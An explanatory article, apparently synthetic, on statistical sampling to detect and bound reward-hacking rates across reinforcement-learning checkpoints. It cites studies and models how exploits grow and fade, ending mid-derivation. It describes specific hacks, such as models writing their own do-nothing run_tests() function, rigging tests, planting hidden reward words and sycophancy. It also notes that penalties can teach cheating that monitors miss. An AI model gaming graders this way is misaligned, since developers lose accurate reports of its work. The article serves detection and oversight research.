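# Sequential sampling for behavior rates that change during reinforcement learning

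## Training runs, checkpoints and the rate of a behavior

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, and a training program adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers of large language models use it after earlier rounds of training on text, often to improve skills whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. A training run can change the model's behavior considerably. Developers want most of these changes, but not when the model learns to score well without doing the task, which happens often enough that they look for it.

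The obvious way to estimate how often a model cheats is to read a random sample of its attempts and count those in which it cheated. But the model keeps changing during training, so the estimate describes only the version that was sampled. If the sample was taken on Monday, the training program may have adjusted the model a hundred times by Thursday.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the policy at one task. It can be a single block of code or a long session in which the model types commands, reads the results and tries again.

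At each training step, the training program draws a batch of tasks and has the policy produce several rollouts for each. The grader scores every rollout. The program then adjusts the policy slightly, making high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring outputs less likely.

How well a rollout did is usually measured relative to other rollouts. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, takes each rollout's score, subtracts the average score of the group of rollouts for the same task, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at a hard problem and only one passes, scoring 1 while the rest score 0. The passing rollout gets a weight of about +3.9 and each failing one about −0.26, so the update strongly reinforces whatever the successful attempt did.

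The program periodically saves a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*. The interval between checkpoints varies. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained models on programming problems for 500 steps, and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and tested it on 163 problems kept out of training.

Developers train new models from checkpoints as well as keeping them as backups. NVIDIA's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how developers took the step-120 checkpoint from the main reinforcement learning stage and trained several specialist models from it. They kept the reasoning specialist after 80 further updates and the video specialist at step 60. Each specialist would have started with any unwanted behavior the step-120 checkpoint had.

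A reviewer can pull rollouts for a given step from the training logs or load the checkpoint and have it attempt tasks afresh. Logged rollouts take no extra compute, but they can come from a slightly earlier policy because many systems generate rollouts and update the policy in parallel. For example, a rollout that enters the update at step 100 may come from the policy of step 99. The Nemotron developers capped this lag at one update in their main stage and two for the reasoning specialist, which is a small error over a run of a hundred steps or more.

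### Overwriting the tests

The grader detects only what its designers built it to detect. An *exploit*, or reward hack, is a way of earning reward without doing the task as intended.

One coding exploit has become a standard laboratory case. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduced an environment in which a small language model can overwrite the tests that decide its score, and Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on the same kind of loophole. The model receives a programming problem and is told that a function named run_tests() will evaluate its solution, but it isn't shown the function. An honest rollout contains only a solution. To exploit the loophole, the model also writes its own run_tests(), which might print a few values and check nothing, and the environment then runs that version. In Deng and colleagues' setup, code that compiles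 earns 0.5 points, and a rollout earns 3 more if it passes either the real tests or the model's own, so a wrong solution that compiles and passes the model's tests scores as much as a correct one.

Exploits don't have to involve code. The work that introduced the overwriting environment also includes a medical conversation task that partly rewards flattery.

Reviewers have to define an exploit before they can count exploits. Deng and colleagues had the real tests and a reference solution, so they could classify rollouts with a program. They labeled a rollout as a hack if its code passed its own tests but failed the real ones, or if its own tests were rigged, even when the solution was correct. Rigged tests were ones that accepted a trivial placeholder, rejected the reference solution, or were weaker than the real suite. Counting only the successful cheats would also be reasonable, and would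 give a lower number from the same rollouts. Below, a *hit* is a reviewed rollout that shows the behavior as the reviewers defined it in advance.

### A rate belongs to a step

The *behavior rate*, written p_t, is the probability that a rollout at training step t shows the behavior. This rate can change at every step, so during training a statement like "the model cheats 2% of the time" is only meaningful for a particular step, such as step 40.

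The rate of a behavior can differ greatly between checkpoints. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often several models cheated on HumanEval, a set of programming problems separate from the training tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate rose from 4% before any of the study's training to 41% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after a preliminary round of training on examples and 17% after the reinforcement learning that followed.

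Nor do rates only climb. The experiments in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also let models rewrite their tests. For roughly the first 10 steps the models tried this often and mostly failed, because they wrote tests that their own solutions could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25 they went back to solving the problems. After that they hit on tests that merely print something, and successful cheating took over the rest of training. A reviewer who sampled only at step 20 would have seen the exploit at its quietest, shortly before it became the main thing the model did. (Updates reinforce whatever earns reward, and what earns reward depends on what else the policy can do at the time.)

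*Onset* is the training step at which an exploit's rate first passes a stated threshold. Deng and colleagues set the threshold at half of sampled rollouts, which suits their aim of forecasting when cheating will dominate a run. A much lower threshold, around 1%, is more useful for catching an exploit early. Their results also show that measuring the rate once before training is not enough to infer how it will change later. Some policies with a higher initial rate took substantially longer to reach onset, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different steps.

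The rate p_t is a probability that we can't observe directly. The logs record the fraction of rollouts at step t that showed the behavior. This fraction differs from p_t by chance, and the difference can be large relative to p_t when the behavior is rare.

### Why people read only a sample

Developers can check every rollout for a known exploit if a program can detect it. Deng and colleagues were able to label more than 19.3 million rollouts from 325 training runs because a program can test whether a run_tests() function accepts a placeholder. Exploits are harder to detect when nobody has described them yet, or when they look like honest work until someone reads them closely. Automated monitors, often language models themselves, can screen every rollout for suspicious conduct, but they produce both false positives and false negatives, so somebody still has to do the slow work of reading carefully.

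Reading every rollout from a large training run is impractical. NVIDIA's *Introducing Nemotron 3 Super* reports about 1.2 million rollouts across 21 environments in that model's reinforcement learning. The main stage for its successor used batches of 8,192 rollouts, so 120 steps come to about 983,000. Each rollout could run to 80,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), and later to 128,000. If a reviewer needed only five minutes per rollout, which is a generous assumption, reading all 983,000 would take about 82,000 hours, or a year's work for about 41 people. Reading 300 would take 25 hours.

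Careful review covers a few hundred or a few thousand rollouts out of a million.

### What a clean sample shows

Take a single checkpoint, and drop the subscript for a moment. If each rollout has probability p of showing the behavior, it has probability 1 − p of not showing it. For n rollouts drawn independently, the chance that none of them shows it is

(1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 300, the probability of seeing no cases is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A reviewer who reads 300 rollouts from a policy that cheats on 1% of attempts will therefore see at least one case about 95% of the time.

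| True rate p | No hits in 100 | No hits in 300 | No hits in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 22% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 37% | 4.9% | below 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.6% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

At the rate in the top row, one cheat per thousand rollouts, a sample of 300 contains no cheats about three times in four. Yet over a run of a million rollouts at that rate, the grader would have rewarded about a thousand exploits.

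In practice reviewers face the reverse problem. They have read n rollouts, found nothing, and want to know how high the rate could still be. The usual approach is to look for the rate at which a clean sample would have been a 5% fluke, and to call that the upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

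p ≈ 3/n

This is called the *rule of three*. If a behavior appears in none of n rollouts, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. For n = 300 the bound is 1% (0.994% without the approximations). According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule entered the medical literature in 1975, and drug safety specialists use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. They also apply it to subgroups, and rollouts call for the same caution. If only 50 of the 300 rollouts come from one family of tasks, the bound for that family is about 6%.

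The 3 comes from the choice of 95%. *SignalCount* (2026), a paper on estimating counts in large collections of records, uses 90%, so its constant is 2.303. Its derivation also shows that drawing rollouts from a finite log without replacement makes a clean sample slightly less likely than the formula gives, so the bound is conservative.

The 95% bound means that if the rate were 1% or higher, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain no hits. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. The bound also assumes that the sample is drawn at random, that reviewers recognize every hit, and that the rollouts are independent. Independence is doubtful when 16 rollouts answer the same prompt.

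Three hundred clean rollouts from step 100 bound the rate only at that step. The formula doesn't account for later updates, so it would give the same 1% whether the rate stayed flat afterward or reached 40% by step 150.

### False alarms, misses and power

Reviewers need a rule for when to act on what they read. The rule can produce a *false alarm*, which is a report that the rate has risen when it hasn't, or a *miss*, which is a failure to report a real rise. The *power* of a rule is the probability that it detects a rise of a given size, or one minus the probability of a miss. Power must be stated for a specific size of rise, because almost any rule will detect a policy that cheats half the time.

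The simplest rule is to read 300 rollouts and raise an alarm at the first hit. This rule has 95% power to detect a rate of 1%, but only 26% power to detect a rate of 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to published safety tests, and uses the term "false certification" for a test that misses a harmful behavior and leads to the model being declared safe. At a true rate of one harmful output per thousand, a test of 313 prompts has a 73.1% chance of finding nothing. Reducing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 prompts, but the largest test set in the paper's review has 2,100.

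Raising an alarm at the first hit works if the behavior never occurs in a healthy policy, but often it does. Suppose a healthy policy shows the behavior in 0.1% of rollouts, through confused attempts that never earn much reward and never spread. The rule then raises a false alarm in 26% of samples of 300 rollouts. Waiting for two hits cuts false alarms to about 4%, but power against a rate of 1% drops from 95% to 80%. A first-hit rule is useless for a model like Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which cheated 4% of the time before training began, because 300 rollouts would almost certainly contain a hit even then. A useful rule for such a model would test whether the rate has risen above its starting level.

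With a fixed sample size, reviewers can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, and reducing both requires reading more rollouts. Doing that at every step soon becomes impractical. Reading 300 rollouts at each of 120 steps means reading 36,000 rollouts, which takes 3,000 hours at five minutes each. Even if reviewers found no exploits at a given step, the rate there could still be nearly 1%. Neighboring checkpoints are similar, though, so reviewers who ignore earlier readings discard most of the evidence they have collected. They need to detect that a rate has begun to rise from a few rollouts per checkpoint, while the exploit is still rare and without halting healthy runs because of false alarms.

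## How an exploit spreads or fades during training

An exploit spreads faster when it earns much more reward than honest work, and faster when it is already common. A toy policy with only two possible responses shows how strong each effect is.

### Growth with two options

Suppose the policy can respond to a task in only two ways. It exploits the grader with probability p or works honestly with probability 1 − p. One adjustable number, the *logit* θ, sets p:

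p / (1 − p) = e^θ

The left side is the odds of the exploit. A logit of 0 means a rate of 50%, −4.6 means 1% and −9.2 means 0.01%.

An exploit's *reward advantage*, D, is its average reward minus the average reward of honest work. In Deng and colleagues' coding setup, where passing the tests earns 3 points, an exploit that always passes has D = 2.1 if honest attempts pass 30% of the time.

The policy's expected reward is the honest average plus D × p. The plain policy gradient, the simplest training rule, changes θ in proportion to the slope of expected reward. Raising θ slightly raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the slope is D × p(1 − p). Converting the change in θ back into a change in p brings in the same factor again:

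dp/dt = D p²(1 − p)²

Here t is time in training steps, scaled to absorb the learning rate.

A *natural gradient* measures the size of an update by how much it changes the output probabilities, not by how much it changes θ. For this policy that means dividing the slope by p(1 − p). The logit then rises at a constant rate D, and

dp/dt = D p(1 − p)

Biologists call this the replicator equation. It describes a population in which each type grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. Since θ increases by the same amount at every step, the odds e^θ grow exponentially.

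The two rules differ most while the exploit is rare. Under the replicator rule, every tenfold rise takes about the same time. Under the plain gradient, a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% takes ten times as long as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. In the table, each rule's speed is set so that the rate rises from 0.01% to 50% in 600 steps.

| Step | Replicator rule | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
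| 150 | 0.1% | 0.013% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 450 | 9% | 0.04% |
| 540 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 594 | 48% | 1.1% |
| 600 | 50% | 50% |

With the plain gradient, the exploit stays rare for a long time and then spreads within a few steps. A reviewer who caught it at 1% of rollouts would have about six steps before it reached half of them.

Researchers have derived versions of both rules for language models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behavior's log-weight gain per batch under GRPO is proportional to its share of rollouts times its mean advantage. The exploit's mean advantage over the average rollout is D(1 − p) in the toy policy, so the report's rule is the plain gradient. Beam's developers used such predictions to forecast which rewards would rise, working from the checkpoint before reinforcement learning, and compared the forecasts with results from 318 training runs.

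*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives something closer to the replicator equation, with added noise. In this equation, an output's probability changes in proportion to itself times a fitness term, which also counts the reinforcement of other outputs, weighted by how far an update on one carries over to another. A language model produces every output with the same parameters, so rewarding one rigged test makes many similar ones more likely. Without this carry-over, a rare output's fitness would shrink along with its probability, and its growth would follow the slower square law.

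### Groups without a hit

Both equations describe averages over many rollouts, but training uses a finite number. If all 16 rollouts in a GRPO group are honest and score the same, every weight is zero and the group doesn't change the model. If the honest rollouts score differently, the update favors the ones that scored higher. In both cases, the group can't reinforce the exploit directly because no rollout contains it. A change to shared parameters may still move the exploit's probability slightly.

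When p is 0.01%, a group of 16 has only about a 0.16% chance of containing a hit. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a rare exploit only limited help. If the other 15 rollouts tie, a lone hit gets a weight of +3.9 however small its lead in raw points, but the division doesn't make groups with a hit more common.

Batch size therefore affects when growth starts. At a rate of 0.01%, a batch of 8,192 rollouts contains 0.8 hits on average, while a batch of 128 contains one about every 78 steps. With small batches, the start depends on when the first few hits happen to occur. This is one reason repeated runs of the same recipe, like those of Deng and colleagues, can reach onset at different steps.

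### A running example

In a hypothetical run that follows the replicator rule with a constant advantage, the odds of the exploit start at 1 to 10,000 and multiply by ten every 150 steps.

| Step | Odds | Rate p_t | Groups of 16 with a hit | Hits in a batch of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.8 |
| 150 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 8 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 1% | 15% | 81 |
| 450 | 0.1 | 9% | 78% | 745 |
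| 600 | 1 | 50% | nearly all | 4,096 |

At step t, the odds are 10^(t/150 − 4). They grow by about 1.5% per step and double every 45 steps. The rate grows just as fast at first, then levels off because it can't pass 100%. At step 750 it is 91%.

These are round numbers chosen for convenience, not measurements. Real runs can be faster, slower or much less smooth.

### Habits that spread alongside reward

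A behavior can also spread without earning reward itself, if it tends to appear in outputs that score well for other reasons. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived an exact expression for this effect and found it was the Price equation, which biologists use to track the average value of a trait from one generation to the next.

Give each output a trait score s, and let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies that output's probability. If an output's trait score doesn't depend on which checkpoint produced it, the change in the average score is the covariance of the two:

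change in average s = Cov(ω, s)

For an exploit, s is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, so the average of s is the behavior rate p. The covariance then equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average ω of hits and that of other rollouts. This gives the replicator equation if the difference stays constant, and the plain gradient if it shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p).

Soubki and colleagues first tried the formula on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's quality. A trait positively correlated with quality became more common, a negatively correlated one became rarer, and the rate of a trait that no action showed could not change.

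They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the model picked a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time, which is better than guessing among four options, ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change in sycophancy over 100 updates.

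The covariance was estimated by taking outputs from one checkpoint and computing their probability under the next. A reviewer could do the same with logged rollouts, but would get no early warning of an exploit missing from the sample, because every s would be 0 and so would the estimated covariance.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it across several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

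A toy model in the blog post *Physics of RL* suggests how variety could have that effect. It divides rollouts into those that reason about reward and those that don't, and the two kinds compete much as in the replicator equation. Each kind also improves with practice, and what the policy learns in one environment partly carries over to others. Reasoning about reward can win because it scores better from the start or because it improves faster. If skill at it carries over well, adding environments helps it win, and enough of them can make up for a very low starting probability. The post cautions against taking the details seriously. For example, the model unrealistically assumes that getting better at the task without reasoning about reward doesn't improve the rollouts that do reason about it.

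If carry-over works like this in large runs, a general-purpose exploit could grow faster than one would predict from its rate in any single family of tasks.

### Starting rates

The running example starts at 0.01%. Under the replicator rule, starting at a rate ten times lower would delay everything that follows by 150 steps and change nothing else. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this behavior "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

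*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, tested this directly by planting exploits whose starting rates could be measured. A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned hidden reward for using a particular word that the prompt didn't mention. Each run lasted 100 steps with batches of 128 rollouts. The last column, calculated here from the published figures, shows how much the logit rose per step on average.

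| Word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% | Logit gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

(A sixth word, "whisper", was already in 84% of stories.)

Under the replicator rule, the last column would be constant. It is nearly constant for the two most common words, but the rarer words grew more slowly. With the speed set to match "forgotten", the replicator rule predicts that "Tuesday" will reach 50% in about 29 steps, and the plain gradient predicts more than 400. It actually took a little over 100 steps, which is between the two predictions. Prime Intellect also concludes that an early "search" phase takes up most of the time when the starting rate is below 1%. At a starting rate of 0.16%, about four in five batches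 would contain no hits.

The lowest starting rates are uncertain. All six published rates match whole-number counts out of 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared in one of 640 stories. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.004% to 0.87%.

Prime Intellect concludes that a lower starting rate delays an exploit but never prevents it. Its data support this for starting rates down to about one in a thousand. If a behavior starts at one in a billion, a run could easily end before the policy produced a single example to reinforce.

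The policy can also pick up a starting rate before reinforcement learning, from the examples developers train it on. *Countdown-Code* uses an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. A second check, which doesn't affect training, records whether the answer is really correct.

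The researchers first trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before starting reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B later cheated in 80–90% of rollouts at their peak and in over 96% of the final evaluation.

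The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, overwrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach.

The researchers fine-tuned models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three versions of Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time, and the share of cheats affected only how soon cheating took over, as the two-option model predicts. But Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the smallest share and around 50% with the larger ones, whereas in the two-option model an exploit with a constant positive advantage always approaches 100%. The advantage may have shrunk as these models got better at the game, or the exploit may have helped on only some of the problems. Some models barely cheated at all, including Llama-3.1-8B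 even after the fine-tuning with 1.2% cheats.

### Competition from the honest task

Prime Intellect also varied how hard the honest task was. The model now had to write about the benefits of exercise while following rules such as avoiding commas and writing exactly five sentences. The hidden word was "silver". The prompt stayed the same between runs, but the grader counted different numbers of rules and combined them in different ways.

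| Honest reward for | Honest score during training | Steps until half of rollouts used "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Passing every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Passing only the easiest rule | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Passing any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden-word exploit spread fastest when the model couldn't improve its honest score, either because the score was already perfect or because the task was too hard.

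The way GRPO calculates weights may explain this. Suppose the hidden word adds 0.1 to a rollout's score, and honest scores within the group have a standard deviation of 0.3. If only one rollout uses the word, it adds only about 0.3 to that rollout's weight. If all the honest scores tie, the same 0.1 is the only difference in the group, and the rollout's weight is +3.9. An exploit can therefore spread faster late in a run just because the policy has stopped learning anything else.

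The same effect can undermine a new safeguard. Prime Intellect added a rule against any word containing the letter "v", which rules out the hidden word "silver", but the word caught on more easily because the rule made a good honest score harder to reach and left the hidden reward unchanged. The word also took off sooner, at step 41 instead of 64, when the model was told not to write about metals. Prime Intellect gives only one figure per setting, so this gap may partly reflect chance.

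In those experiments the exploit had nothing to do with the task. An exploit that tends to appear in good answers can start earlier, because training reinforces it while the policy learns to do the task well. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using an environment called CHERRL. In CHERRL, a model is trained on open-ended tasks, and a language model grades its answers against a list of criteria. An ordinary judge gives each answer a clean score. The training reward is the clean score, plus 0.5 if a second judge detects a planted feature: certain words, a blessing phrase, praise of the answer itself or a particular format.

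Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on two sets of tasks, instruction following (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench). Cheating took hold in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. For each run, they compared the odds of seeing the feature in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps, before any cheating had begun. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

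| Tasks and planted feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench, certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Except for the highest ratio, the order matches what hitchhiking would produce. Self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so learning the task tended to reduce it at first. Six runs are too few to separate hitchhiking from differences in starting rate, which would push in the same direction if features that suit the task also start out more common.

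### Takeoff and silence

Growth after takeoff is usually quick. In Prime Intellect's runs with "silver", the share of rollouts using the word stayed near zero, then climbed to about half over roughly 20 steps. Differences in hidden reward within groups were largest within two steps of the halfway point. This fits both growth equations, since p(1 − p) peaks at 50%, when groups are most evenly split between rollouts with and without the exploit. The differences then vanish as every rollout comes to use the word.

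In five of the six CHERRL runs with cheating, the shortcut's rate rose by at least 40% (apparently percentage points) in the 100 steps after onset. In the running example, the rate rises by at most 37 points in any 100 steps, a little more slowly than in most of these runs.

The format bias on VerInstruct was the slow case. Its rate took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, compared with 35 steps in the running example. Changing the size of the bonus didn't affect this. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model found the format hard to produce, and tested this by asking for each feature directly. Qwen3-4B produced the format in 66% of attempts, against 95% or more for the other features. An exploit that often fails earns less reward on average, and after discovery it will spread slowly while the policy is still learning to carry it out.

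No cheating appeared in the remaining two runs (blessing phrases on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench). Wang and colleagues suggest that the features were too rare in those tasks and might have spread in a longer run. The logs alone aren't enough to tell whether they would have, since the running example would also look flat on any ordinary chart for its first 150 steps.

### What makes a rate fall

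A rate falls when D is negative. The same equations describe the decline, and under the replicator rule the odds shrink by a constant factor at every step.

Developers can make D negative with a penalty. If a monitor catches the exploit with probability q and each catch deducts c points, the average deduction is q × c, and the exploit fades only if that exceeds its advantage. If D is 2.1 before the penalty and the monitor catches 60% of exploits, the penalty has to be more than 3.5 points. A smaller penalty slows the growth without stopping it. The Beam developers used both filters and reward changes to suppress habits such as unnecessary formatting, and their forecasts helped them choose which to use.

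Developers can also close the loophole so that the exploit earns no extra reward. Honest attempts then earn more on average than the exploit on problems that the policy sometimes solves honestly. On problems that it never solves honestly, both earn the same, so D is zero and the reward does not push the exploit rate down.

Better honest work can have the same effect without any intervention. If honest attempts in the coding setup improve from passing 30% of the time to passing 90%, the advantage of an exploit that always passes falls from 2.1 points to 0.3. The exploit still spreads, but seven times more slowly. If the exploit works only 80% of the time, perhaps because the policy writes faulty tests, D is −0.3 and the exploit rate declines. This would explain the early dip in *From Rebound to Remedy*, which ended once the models found rigged tests that worked.

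Cheating can also replace honest solutions. In *Countdown-Code*, some models began cheating when their honest performance stopped improving, and others stopped producing correct solutions they had already learned.

An exploit that fades rarely disappears completely. Under the plain gradient, its rate takes about ten times as long to fall from 1% to 0.1% as from 10% to 1%, because a group of samples without the exploit has nothing to penalize. The remaining exploits can spread again if conditions change. The measured rate can also fall without the model cheating less. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that penalties can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

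### Where onset begins

A rate can rise slowly for hundreds of steps, so the step at which an exploit "began" depends on the definition. Prime Intellect, much like Deng and colleagues, defines takeoff as the step at which the hidden word's rate rises above 50% of rollouts and stays there. In the running example, that is step 600, while a 10% threshold gives step 457 and a 1% threshold gives step 300.

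Chance alone can push the measured rate over a low threshold. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and someone declares onset at the first batch of 128 rollouts with more than 1% hits, which means at least two hits. Any one batch has less than a 1% chance of reaching that, but over 100 steps the chance that at least one batch does is about 53%. Requiring the rate to stay above the threshold, or averaging over neighboring steps, makes these false detections rarer but places onset slightly later.

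To judge how well an automated agent could locate the onset of an exploit from training logs, Wang and colleagues needed reference onsets. They used two signals, averaged over neighboring steps. The first was the gap between the training reward and the clean score. These differ only by the planted bonus of 0.5, so the gap is half the share of answers that received the bonus. The second was the share of high-scoring answers that showed the shortcut. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds, they found the first step at which both signals passed their thresholds, and they took the most common result as the onset.

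The earliest and latest of the 12 results were steps 460 and 466 for self-praise on HealthBench, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered. For the slow format case, they were steps 301 and 443. No single step marks the onset of an exploit that grows that slowly, so a detector that reports step 380 isn't clearly late.

Wang and colleagues have a clean score only because they planted the bias themselves. Developers watching an ordinary run usually have only the behavior rate, or an estimate of it, and have to pick a threshold. With batches of 8,192, the policy in the running example would produce about 5,300 exploits before the rate reached 1% and about 370,000 before it reached 50%.

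## What one checkpoint shows, and how to spread samples over many

"How often did the model cheat?" can mean four different things, and the answers can be far apart.

| Quantity | Meaning | Plan that estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Current rate | p_t at the latest checkpoint | Random sample of that checkpoint's rollouts |
| Average rate | Mean of p_t over every step so far | Random sample from the pooled logs of the run |
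| Peak rate | Highest p_t at any step | Separate samples from many checkpoints |
| Final rate | p_t when training ends | Audit of the finished model |

Developers need the current rate to decide whether a run should continue. Multiplying the average rate by the number of rollouts gives the number of exploits the policy has produced. The final rate describes the model that users will get. The peak matters to developers who train new models from intermediate checkpoints, as NVIDIA did, because they could pick a checkpoint with a high rate.

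A sample from one checkpoint estimates the rate at that checkpoint, not the peak rate, and the highest fraction seen at any checkpoint tends to overestimate the peak. Suppose the true rate stays at 0.1% and reviewers read 60 rollouts at each of ten checkpoints. They have a 45% chance of finding the behavior at one or more checkpoints, and one hit in 60 gives an estimate of 1.7%.

A pooled average can hide a late rise in an exploit's rate. If the rate grows from 0.01% to 50% over 600 steps under the plain policy gradient, it averages only about 0.1%, because the exploit is common for just the last few steps. A sample of 300 rollouts from the pooled logs would usually contain no exploits. That would give an upper bound of 1%, which is correct for the average even though half of the finished model's attempts are exploits. Ten rollouts from the final checkpoint would almost certainly include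 an exploit.

A final audit can miss an exploit that was common earlier in training. Suppose the exploit in the running example grows until step 450, when it reaches 9%, and developers then add a penalty that shrinks its odds tenfold every 150 steps. By step 750 the rate is back to 0.1%, and an audit of 300 rollouts finds no exploits 74% of the time. With batches of 8,192 rollouts, the policy has by then produced about 101,000 exploits. A pooled sample of 300 rollouts from all 750 steps would contain at least one exploit 99% of the time, since the average rate is about 1.6%.

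A low current rate also doesn't show whether an exploit is over. *From Rebound to Remedy* found a period of little cheating, between about steps 10 and 25, in both models across five random seeds. Its length depended on how much reward the models could earn without cheating. When the researchers let fewer correct solutions count toward each update, successful cheating returned sooner. On easier problems, one of the two models never resumed cheating. A reviewer who sampled during this period could have seen a low rate whether or not cheating later returned.

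### How a clean result expires

In the running example, the true rate at step 150 is 0.1%. A sample of 300 rollouts has no hits 74% of the time, and a reviewer can then conclude that the rate is probably below 1%. But if the rate were just under 1% and grew as fast as in the running example, it would reach about 9% after 150 more steps and 50% after 300.

To carry a bound forward, add the largest plausible growth to its log-odds. If U is the upper bound at step t, and g is the most that the exploit's logit could rise per step, the bound h steps later is

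logit(U at step t + h) = logit(U at step t) + g × h

where logit(U) is ln(U / (1 − U)). In the running example, g is ln(10)/150, or about 0.015. Prime Intellect's hidden words grew much faster, with average gains of 0.06 per step for "Tuesday" and 0.23 for "midnight".

| Steps since 300 clean rollouts | Bound if g = 0.015 | Bound if g = 0.06 | Bound if g = 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
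| 20 | 1.4% | 3% | 50% |
| 50 | 2% | 17% | over 99% |
| 150 | 9% | 99% | over 99% |
| 300 | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

The value of g is an assumption that the clean sample can't support. The fastest growth in earlier runs of the same recipe, plus some margin, is a reasonable starting point, but it stops applying if developers change the reward or the mix of tasks. If an exploit follows the plain gradient, a g taken from its fastest stretch overstates growth while the exploit is rare, which makes the bound too pessimistic but still safe.

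Reading more rollouts at one checkpoint postpones the expiry only a little. Three thousand clean rollouts give a bound of 0.1%, which takes 150 steps to climb to 1% in the running example. The 2,700 rollouts beyond the first 300 take 225 hours to read at five minutes each, and they gain the reviewer 150 steps. Gaining another 150 steps would take 30,000 rollouts in total.

Old samples still provide some evidence about the current rate. If the odds can grow by at most a factor of e^(gh) in h steps, a small rate p today implies a rate of at least about p × e^(−gh) at the earlier step. So n clean rollouts from h steps ago count as much as n × e^(−gh) clean rollouts now. At the running example's growth rate, 300 clean rollouts from 150 steps ago count as much as 30 now.

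A reviewer who reads 60 rollouts every 50 steps can add these shrinking contributions: 60 from the latest check, 28 from the one before, then 13, 6 and so on, for a total of about 112. If all the rollouts are clean, the bound is 3/112, or 2.7%, compared with 5% from the latest 60 alone.

### Dividing a budget over checkpoints

Suppose reviewers read n_t rollouts from step t, for several different steps. The chance that a single step's sample contains no hits is (1 − p_t)^(n_t). If the samples are independent, the chance that all of them are clean is the product of these terms. For small p_t, 1 − p_t is very nearly e^(−p_t), so

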